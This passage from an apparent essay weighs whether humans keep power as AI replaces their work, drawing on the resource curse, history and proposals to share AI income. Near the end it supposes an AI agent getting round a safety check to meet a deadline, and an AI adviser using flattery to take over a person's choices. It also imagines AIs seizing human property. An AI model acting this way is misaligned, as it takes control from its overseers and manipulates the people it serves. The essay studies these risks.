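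It is hard to tell how much of people's influence is implicit. Kulveit and colleagues write that its importance is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That also means nobody can be sure it matters as much as they think. The closest thing to a test is a society whose rulers needed most people less than usual.

### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues apply their argument to the economy, culture and the state. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP. People who lost their wages could therefore lose influence both as workers and as customers. The damage could begin early, because students and companies have less reason to invest in a skill they expect machines to take over. The paper calls the result relative disempowerment if people remain well off while their share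 of the economy shrinks, and absolute disempowerment if they struggle to meet basic needs.

In the argument about culture, beliefs and customs spread from person to person, and a belief that is bad for its followers tends to die out with them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, have almost disappeared. But if machines can write about a belief, recommend it and repeat it to one another, it could keep spreading however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models take on the same character. This did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so the case only partly matches the prediction.

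AI could eventually replace the state's taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers. It could also help a government spot protests and stop them before they grow.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can harm one another as easily as they can correct one another. Governments can correct an industry by regulating it, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one place can also create a weakness in another. Suppose a government taxes automated companies and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens then rely for their living on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue.

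Such effects lead to a collapse only if they are strong enough. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and every point they lose in the economy or politics makes them lose half a point in the other. Each further loss is smaller than the last, and the total comes to about 13 points of economic influence and 7 of political influence. If every point lost instead made them lose more than one point in the other, the losses would grow until people had no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect such effects but don't estimate their size.

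The same links can also work in people's favour. After British working men won the vote, they helped elect the parliament that passed the Trade Disputes Act of 1906, which stopped employers from suing unions for the cost of a strike. Political influence brought them economic influence, which they could use to gain more of both. People who still have the vote when their wages start to fall could try to do the same.

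### Why AI income might resemble oil income

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on money. They start from the "resource curse", in which many countries with valuable oil or minerals have poor citizens and bad governments. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxes on its people. Such a government gains little by building schools, because it can sell the oil whether or not most people can read.

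According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money as taxpayers, workers or customers, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. If AI did the work, the first reason would disappear. They argue that even if parents always want human teachers, somebody has to pay for the school, and a government that expects no return from educated citizens has less reason to do so.

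Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to prepare their people for other work, and even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials. A government with sufficiently capable AI and robots would have neither that reason nor that need.

They also propose treating it as a warning sign when government revenue starts to look like that of a resource exporter. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. By their figures, oil supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These numbers are a good reason to doubt the sign, because Norway and the Congo depend on resources to a similar extent, yet Norway is one of the richest democracies and nearly three-quarters of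 Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day.

Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, shares the general worry. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped by the idea" that the economy needs the population as a whole. If people lose that economic leverage, he writes, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". He says he worries this is already starting to happen.

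Amodei is mainly concerned with private fortunes. John D. Rockefeller, the richest American of the late nineteenth century, had wealth equal to about 2 per cent of the country's GDP. A similar share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei thinks AI could produce fortunes in the trillions, and that a few people that rich could effectively control what governments do. Elections could still go on as usual. In Drago and Laine's scenario, the government itself grows rich and stops needing its citizens.

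A government might also run short of money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, repeat the comparison with oil states, but warn that governments could lose their income from taxes on wages while AI companies moved their profits to low-tax countries. A government in that position would still have to answer to somebody, because it would depend heavily on the companies or on whoever lent it money. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, which governments would collect where people use the AI. If the tax worked, it would relieve the shortage, but it would also give governments the kind of income that worries Drago and Laine. Irwin and colleagues recommend passing the tax before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

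### What oil did to democracy

Michael Ross, an American political scientist, gave the oil argument its best-known statistical test. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil and mineral wealth tended to make governments less democratic, outside the Middle East as well as within it. He examined three possible reasons and found at least some support for each:

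- **The rentier effect:** a government with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously, so they have less reason to demand a say.
- **The repression effect:** oil money pays for police and soldiers.
- **The modernisation effect:** oil can make a country rich without the social and cultural changes, such as wider education, that tend to lead to democracy.

The repression effect applies most easily to AI, since AI could both fund police and soldiers and make them more effective. The modernisation effect applies poorly to rich democracies, which already have educated populations. The rentier effect depends on the claim that taxes make people demand representation, which not everyone accepts. Ross quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts but not pressure for democracy.

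Others doubted the whole result because dictatorship may cause dependence on oil. A bad government can ruin the rest of the economy and leave the country with little else to sell. To address this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and asked whether they became less democratic as their resource income grew. They found no general tendency to do so. Of 53 countries that relied heavily on resources, they judged that at most eight might have suffered a resource curse.

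In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with oil became democracies at almost the same rate as those without it. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. The gap was larger for countries that produced at least $500 worth of oil per person a year. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry or forced the companies to accept less.

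This explanation is plausible, but Ross was defending his own earlier finding, and the evidence for a curse now comes from only a few decades. During those decades, communism collapsed in many countries that happened to have little oil, which would make the gap between oil-rich and oil-poor countries look larger than the effect of oil alone. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, report that scholars still disagree about whether a political resource curse exists.

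If Andersen and Ross are right, AI income would make governments less accountable only if governments received it. A country whose AI profits went to foreign shareholders would have different problems. Their result is also mostly about dictatorships that stay dictatorships, so it is much weaker evidence about whether a windfall can destroy an established democracy, which is what Amodei fears.

Norway is the most encouraging case. When it found oil in the 1960s, it had long been a stable democracy with an honest and capable civil service. It put much of the money into a public fund that is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. However, Norwegians went on doing nearly all the country's other work and paying most of its taxes, so Norway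 shows only that a democracy can survive great unearned wealth while its government still needs its people.

Dictatorships with similar incomes have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same years, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they face a serious threat of revolt. Oman's sultan took power in 1970, during a rebellion.

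Oman's experience supports the idea that people need some leverage, but Omanis' leverage didn't come from their work. Drago and Laine doubt that such leverage would last in a country with advanced AI, because rulers could use surveillance and cheap drones to defeat a rebellion and could then take the benefits back. Omanis gained clinics and schools and lived far better than before, but they still had little political power.

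### Strikes, revolts and the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites gave the vote to poorer people, who would use it to tax them, because they feared revolution and could not make a believable promise to keep sharing their wealth once the threat had passed. Suppose workers can threaten a revolution only in a rare year of crisis, and winning one would be worth 40 to them over the next decade. The elite offers them 10 a year to stay calm, but everyone knows it will stop paying when the crisis has passed, so the offer is worth only 10. If the workers get the vote instead, they can collect 10 every year, or 100 over the decade, so they accept and the elite avoids losing everything.

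In this theory, if the threat were always present, workers could rely on the elite to keep paying, because stopping would always be dangerous. The workers would therefore have less need of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, developed social insurance before it had a fully democratic government.

Their theory only partly supports the idea that people gain rights because rulers need their work, because a revolution can frighten an elite even if the people taking part have no jobs. Strikes are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. In April 1893 a general strike in Belgium pushed parliament into giving all adult men the vote, though it gave extra votes to men with property or education. Workers struck again in 1902 for equal votes and failed, even though employers needed them as much as before. Equal votes for men came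 only after the First World War.

War may have mattered more than strikes for taxes on the rich. In *Taxing the Rich*, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2016) studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich steeply when they fought wars with mass armies. Giving everyone the vote made much less difference by itself. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage explain these wartime increases mainly by fairness. When the government was forcing poorer men to fight while businesses profited from the war, it was hard to argue against taxing the rich more.

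Weapons may have affected political power much earlier too. Drago and Laine describe research on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. If machines replaced soldiers, power and wealth could become more concentrated. But ancient states differed in many other ways, and citizens of a modern democracy don't normally have to win their rights in battle.

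### Rulers who enslaved the workers they needed

Being needed is not enough to bring people rights, since workers were often not freest where they were scarcest. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants, and landowners who don't work, but never all three. If land is free, a peasant can farm for himself, so a landowner would have to pay him nearly everything he produced. A landowner who wants to live off the peasant's work therefore has to stop him from leaving. Russia gained a great deal of land in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and over the same period its rulers tied the peasants to their lords, completing the process in a law code of 1649.

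Domar knew that scarcity doesn't always have this effect. The Black Death killed a large part of England's population in the fourteenth century. Landowners tried to hold down wages and keep their peasants in place, but serfdom still declined.

Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, show how a labor shortage can lead to either more coercion or less. When workers are scarce, what they produce is worth more, so employers gain more by forcing them to work. But scarce workers can also earn more elsewhere, which makes them harder to hold by force. If they have somewhere to go, such as a town that will take them in, the second effect can outweigh the first and they become freer. If they can't get away, employers may coerce them more.

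People therefore seem to gain power when others need their work and they are able to withhold it. If rulers need people's work but people cannot withhold it, rulers have a reason to keep them alive and working, as Wright argued about exploiters in general, but not to give them rights. This narrows the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Automation would destroy a bargaining position that workers have only in some societies, and it would also remove a motive for forced labour.

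### Citizens who already live without working

A person's rights do not depend on that person's work. Hundreds of millions of people have rights without having jobs. Pensioners in rich democracies often have more political influence than the young, because they vote in large numbers. Children and people with severe disabilities keep their legal protections even if they never earn anything.

Pensioners and children might still depend politically on people who work. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old and partly because they don't want to pay for their parents directly. Children have parents who vote and pay taxes. In Britain, a man who received poor relief could lose his right to vote until 1918, but the 1908 law that introduced pensions said that receiving one would not take away anyone's right to vote.

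People who do no work were in the greatest danger under a government that openly judged them by their usefulness. Nazi officials began systematically killing disabled people in 1939 and described their care as a waste of resources. Hitler ordered the gassing stopped in August 1941, after relatives and clergy had protested, but doctors went on killing patients by other means. The government wanted the support of some of the protesters during the war, which gave them a protection the victims lacked.

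On the other hand, disabled people have gained many legal rights since the 1970s, in countries that could easily have managed without their work. Campaigners won these rights largely by persuading other citizens that disabled people were owed them. Most of those citizens had jobs, so the case cannot show whether moral beliefs would be enough to secure rights in a society that needed nobody's work, and no such society has ever existed.

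Supporting everyone might then be easier. At present, pensions come out of income that other people have to work for. If machines made output eleven times as large, as in Korinek and Suh's example, a government could replace everyone's old income with about 9 per cent of the total, even if wages had vanished. The machines' owners might resent paying this, but they would have far more left than they have now. The low cost makes generosity more likely, but it doesn't give recipients any power over the people who pay.

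### How long rights could outlast their causes

Rights can outlast the conditions that helped produce them. Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s and the United States in 1973, and neither then took the vote away from people it no longer expected to fight. The higher taxes on the rich didn't last as long. The top rate of American income tax fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988. Scheve and Stasavage think the end of mass warfare weakened the case for such taxes, although lower taxes also had support for other reasons. If AI had a similar effect, people might keep the vote for a long time but lose some of the benefits it had won them.

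Venezuela is a reason not to rely too much on Norway's example. It held competitive elections for about four decades after 1958, while oil paid for much of its government, and then gradually became a dictatorship. Its institutions were weaker than Norway's, and oil was not the only cause. But in 1990 an observer could have cited more than thirty years of elections as evidence that its democracy was safe.

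A government cannot replace its whole army, police force and civil service at once, so for some time it would still need people who could refuse orders. Existing constitutions, courts and elections would also make it harder to take rights away, because many people expect officials to follow the rules and would resist if they did not. These protections give people time to act, but it is unclear how much, because the evidence comes from oil states whose governments still needed human staff and rich democracies whose populations still worked.

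It is therefore safer to settle how to share the income from AI while workers still have something to bargain with. Amodei tells billionaires to support well-designed taxes now, because otherwise they will get a bad version "designed by a mob". That is a good argument as long as ordinary people can force a tax on the rich. If ordinary people lost their economic leverage and, as he fears, the vote stopped working, billionaires could ignore his warning.

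## Would owning the machines keep humans in charge?

A retired dentist with shares and a paid-off house doesn't need an employer. If machines did all the work and people owned the machines, everyone might live as the dentist does, on income from property. Their claim on the economy wouldn't depend on anyone needing their work. But most people would start with very little property, and their claims would hold only if something made others honour them.

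### Retiring among robots

The economist Robin Hanson set out a hopeful version of this idea in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thought sharing a law with machines mattered more than giving them the right values, which many people who worried about advanced AI considered essential. He asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want a place where things were cheap and the law protected them from theft and violence, and few would study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Once robots are far more capable than people, he argued, people will be like someone choosing where to retire. They will have few skills to offer, so they will mainly need the inhabitants to respect their savings.

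Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings today could support many descendants if property stayed secure, because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, $10,000 grows to about $1.3 million in a century. Richer neighbours might still outbid those descendants for scarce things such as sea views.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post that examines Hanson's claim, gives a reason to doubt that machines would respect people's savings. A powerful AI would seem to gain from taking someone's property whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything the person might produce with it. The less people produce, the more often that is true. Hanson's answer depends on the machines using the same law to keep the peace among themselves. If an AI that owns a data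 centre relies on the same courts as a person who owns a flat, a ruling that takes away the flat also makes the AI's ownership of the data centre less secure.

However, property law can survive the seizure of one group's property. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land, then sold much of it to gentlemen. The courts went on protecting everyone else's property, including the buyers'. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that AI systems might likewise agree to take human property while respecting one another's, as has often happened to groups with wealth but little other power. Hanson's law would therefore protect people best if their property were hard to separate from the machines', for example because people and machines owned shares in the same companies.

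Some critics would still rather work on machines' values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that trading with the world economy is much less good for a person than having the world economy want above all to please them. That outcome would be better, but the objection doesn't make it easier to reach. A reader of Hanson's post raised a harder problem, which is that if engineers can build robots that value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other values too. Relying on law is therefore a real alternative to giving machines good values only if they would obey the law for their own reasons.

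Salib and Goldstein (2026) try to supply such reasons. They argue that current law leaves people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does best by permanently disabling it, even though a fight would greatly harm both. They would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. An AI that could earn and keep money would have something to lose if the law broke down. It could also invest the money, so people would no longer be the only owners.

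### Who would own the machines?

Even if only people could own machines, most of the income might go to very few of them. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past, because as the rich accumulated capital, each additional unit earned less and workers earned more. This effect stops limiting inequality once machines can work without people.

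Income and wealth in the United States are already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of those shares, and the poorer half of the country owns 1 per cent. About half of that poorer group's wealth is in homes, which are no use for making chips or robots.

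The gap could then keep widening. Large investors can buy into private companies that are closed to small savers, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Suppose a rich family earns 12 per cent a year on its wealth and saves nine-tenths of that income, while a middle-class family earns 10 per cent and saves half. If the rich family starts with 1,000 times as much wealth, it will have nearly 15,000 times as much after 50 years. Poor countries would also stop catching up, because they have grown by putting cheap labour to better use.

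Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They think the tax would have to be global, because fast growth makes capital easier to move. If investors own equal amounts in two countries and put all their new investment in the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade at 5 per cent interest, or after a year at 100 per cent.

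In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He argues that labour's share of income falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital grows without limit. Unlimited growth is hard to sustain because rapid progress makes machines obsolete. If savers want a 3 per cent annual return and a machine loses 30 per cent of its value a year, the next machine has to earn 33 per cent of its price each year, no matter how many already exist. If new machines earn less than that, investment eventually levels off, perhaps with 70 or 80 per cent of income going to capital.

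This matters a great deal to workers, but much less for the worry about concentration. If 80 per cent of income went to owners of capital, and capital were owned as unequally as shares are today, the richest 1 per cent would get 43 per cent of all income through their capital alone.

Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger. Suppose savers insist on earning 5 per cent after tax, and the government takes half of what they earn. Machines must then earn 10 per cent before tax, so companies buy fewer of them, and workers with fewer machines earn less. A global tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing. This is a good reason not to rush into heavy capital taxes while most people live on wages. The objection is weaker once people get most of their income from the tax. Mowshowitz also points out that a very small tax would pay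 for a great deal in an economy that rich.

Voters might demand such a tax. In the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander suggests that people who tolerate large fortunes because capitalism drives growth may be less generous to "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because nobody would need the incentive of high pay to work hard.

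Other critics find the whole picture implausible because they doubt that human owners would stay in command. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who compares relying on legal title against a superintelligence to waving a card at the sea that says "I OWN YOU" in crayon. The technology analyst Ben Thompson also doubts that such capable machines would remain under human control and present-day property law. But in *AI Power Now and in 100 Years*, he expects that as long as people exist, they will want other people and will build economies around that.

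### What happened to the landowners

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people would lose their dominance even if they owned everything at the start and nobody used force. He compares them with the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, and was at best a minor force one or two centuries later.

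Part of his explanation is that capital changed its form. Wealth had mostly been farmland, but factories and railways grew much faster. Landowners could have sold land and invested in industry, but much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders found hard to identify or buy into. An index fund has the same weakness today, because it holds established companies and misses most start-ups.

Millidge also expects value to pass from owners to the machines. Suppose people own all the computing and rent it to independent AI agents for $100 an hour. An agent that can make $300 an hour with it keeps $200, unless the owners understand its business well enough to charge more. The agent can then save up and buy its own computers. If the original owners' share of all capital shrinks by 1 per cent with each round of investment, they lose half of it after 69 rounds, or after seven if it shrinks by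 10 per cent a round.

The history of the British aristocracy supports his conclusion better than it supports these reasons. Some landowners invested early in industry. The Duke of Bridgewater paid for a canal that opened in 1761 to carry coal from his mines, and other peers owned coalfields, docks and land under growing cities. Aristocrats still dominated British cabinets a century later. Their decline came mostly after the 1870s, when cheap American grain pushed down farm rents. Later governments taxed their estates more heavily, and in 1911 Parliament ended the House of Lords' power to veto most laws. Competition and politics therefore probably hurt them at least as much as failing to invest in the right firms.

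Peers also brought new money into the old families by marrying the daughters of American industrialists, and some landed families remain extremely rich. The Duke of Westminster's family owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London and is worth around £10 billion. The economists Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed rare surnames through English records of wealth at death from 1858 to 2012, and found that family wealth was still correlated across five generations. Their study covers rich families of every kind, not just landed ones, but it suggests a fortune can long outlast the political dominance that once went with it.

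A larger weakness in the comparison is that industrialists kept their profits because they worked for themselves, whereas an obedient AI that built a new industry would build it for its owner. The old owners would then own the new capital too. Wealth passes to machines only if they can hold property, openly or through people who act for them, and use it for their own goals. Accordingly, Millidge wants to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people, and he sees little direct economic reason to build them.

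This conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property so that they have a stake in peace. Mowshowitz thinks AIs would find it hard to do business without property rights, but would end up with all the capital if they had them.

### Owners whom the state doesn't need

Obedient machines might not protect their owners from the government. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, the programmer Fernando Borretti pictures an automated society as a pyramid. Machines at the bottom do all the work, and the state at the top enforces property rights. Between them is a thin layer of shareholders who contribute nothing that the machines or the state need. Borretti imagines a war in which the state wants the shareholders' factories. They go to court, but they have no army and no work to withhold, so the state takes their shares, and the next day the machines do the same jobs under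 a new board.

One objection is that states that respect property grow richer than those that don't. Borretti replies that this is true because people work less when they expect to lose what they make, whereas an aligned AI would go straight back to work for its new owner. Trammell and Patel make a point about equality that also supports his reply. They argue that a state that owned all the capital could still let AI entrepreneurs compete, so it would not need central planning. Private savers might stop investing after a seizure, but by then the state could do the investing itself.

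Japan's government did something similar in the 1870s. The samurai, a hereditary warrior class, lived on stipends that used up a large part of the government's revenue. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, so it no longer needed the samurai as soldiers, and in 1876 it forced them to exchange their stipends for bonds that left many of them much poorer. Some rebelled the next year, and the conscript army defeated them. The most prominent members of the class, the former feudal lords, got the best terms. They received enough to stay rich, and some invested it in banks and railways.

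Borretti says his disagreement with his critics is about how much political power the rich have, and he thinks they have little. Amodei fears that a few people with enormous fortunes could control governments. Small shareholders have reason to worry in both cases. A government that could expropriate billionaires could also expropriate small shareholders, and a government that billionaires controlled might not care about a few shares in somebody's pension. Small shareholders' main protection is that there are many of them, which helps only if their votes still count.

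### Income without control

Owning a business can bring income, legal title and the power to direct it, but these often belong to different people. A nurse whose pension fund holds shares in a thousand companies will get some of their profits, but the fund votes on her behalf and executives run the companies. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, owns roughly 13 per cent of Meta but has about 60 per cent of the votes, because his shares carry extra voting rights.

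People can also legally own something after losing control of it. In April 1944 the American government took control of the retailer Montgomery Ward, whose chairman had refused to obey a wartime labour order, and soldiers carried him out of his office. The shareholders still owned the company, and the government handed it back the following month. Many of the monks Henry VIII evicted lost their land and any say over it, and were left with only pensions, which they depended on the Crown to keep paying.

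Millidge expects people to lose control of the economy before they lose ownership of it. Managers already know far more about a company than its investors, who spread their attention over many companies. AI managers would be faster, better informed and better at coordinating with one another. People could therefore remain the economy's legal owners long after they had stopped making its decisions.

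Shareholders today have limited power, but they can sometimes replace a company's directors. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded larger investors to elect three of its candidates to the board. That was possible because outsiders could judge the company's performance, other people could do the directors' jobs, and the staff would obey a new board. The owners of a company run by AI would need the same conditions. If they couldn't judge its plans and could only replace its AI with another copy from the same supplier, their votes would change very little. They might still receive dividends for years, but they would have given up control of the company.

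### Would a smaller share be so bad?

Millidge thinks people could lose power peacefully without becoming miserable. He says a minor rich person with a country house today is probably better off than a powerful lord was several centuries ago, because of modern medicine and easier travel. People might live in great abundance while their share of the economy shrank towards zero. Mowshowitz would gladly accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times his present wealth, even if other people owned galaxies, as long as everyone was secure.

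The argument is persuasive about most goods. If the economy grew a thousandfold and the human share of income fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, people would still have ten times as much money as before. But if machines bid up the price of land or energy a thousandfold, people could afford only a hundredth as much of it as they can now. People could therefore live comfortably on a tiny share only if they could still buy the scarce things they need to live.

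Security is harder to guarantee. The aristocrats' descendants became ordinary citizens with the same legal rights as the people who had replaced them, and could take jobs in the new economy. People displaced by machines might have neither advantage. Borretti objects to the bargain even if the machines are kind, because people would depend on masters they could not resist. Someone who values only comfort can dismiss that objection, but comfort is worth less when others can withdraw it at any time and people have no way to defend it.

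### Sharing the income

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals for giving everyone some of the income from AI. A universal basic income is a regular payment to everybody. Universal basic capital gives everyone a non-sellable stake in companies. One version would make large firms transfer some of their shares to a public fund.

| Proposal | What people would get | Who would have to enforce it |
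|---|---|---|
| Basic income paid for by taxing capital | Cash | Tax authorities in many countries, or investors will move their money |
| Universal basic capital | A stake in companies | A government that makes firms hand over shares, and courts that protect them |
| Permits to build chips and robots | Cash from selling the permits | Inspectors who can find unlicensed factories |
| Taxes on land and energy | Cash | National governments, since land cannot move |
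| A cap on investors' profits | Whatever the company's charity provides | The company's board and the courts |

Growiec and colleagues favour basic capital, or a basic income that rises with the income from capital. A stake in companies grows with them, while a cash payment can fall behind unless the law ties it to their profits. Owners would have a reason to lobby against that link. People must not be able to sell their stakes, or those who needed money would sell and ownership would become concentrated again.

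The tax on tokens that Irwin and colleagues propose could raise money early on. But Growiec and colleagues expect software to become plentiful while chips and robots remain scarce, so the tax would eventually apply to a shrinking part of the economy. A consumption tax discourages investment less than a capital tax does, but it would not cover machines that used resources for anything other than human consumption. Permits would be harder to evade than taxes on existing machines, because companies would have to buy permits before building anything.

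Land taxes depend least on cooperation between countries. According to Trammell and Patel, natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of all income, so taxing them could not do much to reduce inequality. Such taxes could still prevent poverty. If output became eleven times as large, as in Korinek and Suh's example, 5 per cent of it would be more than half of current output.

Private promises are easier to break. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to its nonprofit arm. Alexander called this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, though OpenAI had already announced plans to change its structure when he wrote. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, of which the nonprofit received about 26 per cent. Investors had wanted the change because the cap limited their profits, and it would have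 limited them most if AI became enormously profitable, which was the situation it was meant for.

Most of the other proposals need a government that can make the owners of AI pay and still answers to people who own very little. Alexander suggests that when a parent company and the state conflict, governments check which one AI systems are instructed to obey, and ask companies to choose the state. That would help an elected government collect taxes, but it would also give whoever runs the government a workforce that never refuses orders.

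## What hold do people have over machines that need them less and less?

Taxing or outvoting the owners of machines achieves little if nobody can control the machines. People who expect humans to stay in charge usually say that humans set the machines' goals, can switch them off, and run the mines, chip factories and power stations that machines depend on. All of this is broadly true today. How long it stays true depends on how much machines still need people, and on how reliably operators can switch off a machine that is better than they are at most things.

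### People set the goals

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of the view that people can keep control of AI by setting its goals. In an interview with TIME in January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that AI systems will be "subservient to us" however smart they become, because "we set their goals". He argued that the desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. In his account, humans have it because they evolved in groups with hierarchies, while orangutans are clever but not social and don't have it. He has also compared AI systems to the staff of politicians and business leaders, who are often smarter than their boss and still follow orders. If somebody builds a badly behaved AI, he expects smarter, good ones to take it down, as the police do with criminals.

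This is a good reason to doubt that machines will crave power for its own sake, but a machine could resist control without craving power. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to finish a job by Friday, and a safety check would delay it until Monday. Getting round the check would help the agent meet the deadline, so it has a reason to do so even if it has no interest in power. The comparison with staff is weaker still, because a politician's aide has a salary to lose, and the politician can usually tell whether the aide has done what was asked.

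Giving a machine a goal is also harder than LeCun's phrase suggests. Companies train today's models largely by rewarding good answers, and a model can learn a goal slightly different from the one its trainers intended. LeCun (2024) seems to accept this, since he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" in slides for a talk at Harvard. His claim is therefore more convincing for the kind of machine he would like to build than for the ones companies already use.

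People may also set goals that a machine has led them to adopt. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who follows an AI adviser some of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Flattering or engaging messages make the person follow the advice more often, and the habit fades once the adviser stops encouraging it. The adviser can use the influence it has to gain more. In the end, the person would still give every instruction, but the instructions would mostly come from the adviser. The model is deliberately oversimplified and leaves out the way many sensible people use advice, such as a driver who hears "turn right", guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route.

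### Who depends on whom?

AI models run on chips in data centres. People mine the copper, make the chips and run the power stations, so in principle they could stop every model in the world by refusing to work.

Some of these people could stop the machines much faster than others. If an electricity company cut off a data centre, the backup generators would run out of fuel within days unless somebody delivered more. A strike in the chip factories would take much longer to have an effect, because chips already in use last for years, and a copper miners' strike would take longer still. A power cut that stopped the machines would also harm people, by stopping the payments, deliveries and hospital software that run on them. So it matters which side would lose more and which could last longer without the other.

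The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave the classic account of how a relation like this can reverse in his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two people fight because each wants the other to recognise him as free. One of them fears death, gives in and becomes the servant. The master gets everything he wants without working for it, but the only person who recognises him is someone he doesn't respect, and he depends on the servant for whatever he consumes. The servant comes to see himself as independent through his work shaping things.

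If people are the master and machines the servant, part of the story fits well. People would depend on work they no longer knew how to do, which may already be starting to happen to some doctors and pilots. The part about recognition fits only if a machine can have a view of itself, and nobody knows whether one can.

The servant obeys because he is afraid of being killed. He doesn't depend on the master's work, since the master makes nothing. A master can therefore have a hold over a servant who could manage well without him, as long as the threat is real. People currently have both kinds of hold over machines, since they supply what machines need and can also shut them down. If machines took over the mines and factories, people would have only the threat of shutting them down.

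### How much would an uncaring machine leave to people?

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) models these two kinds of hold mathematically. In biology, "mutualism" is a relationship that benefits both partners, such as the one between bees and flowers. Mohseni asks when people would be better off than they were before AI, even if the AI cared nothing about them. He treats humanity and AI as two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources. He assumes only that machines behave as if they pursue goals, and makes no claim about whether they have feelings or intentions.

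Three quantities matter most:

- **Independence (θ):** the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need people at all.
- **The cost people can impose (γ):** the output the AI would lose if people and the AI failed to reach an agreement, as a fraction of the most it could ever produce.
- **The share people need (x<sub>h</sub>):** the share of all resources that would make people exactly as well off as they were before AI.

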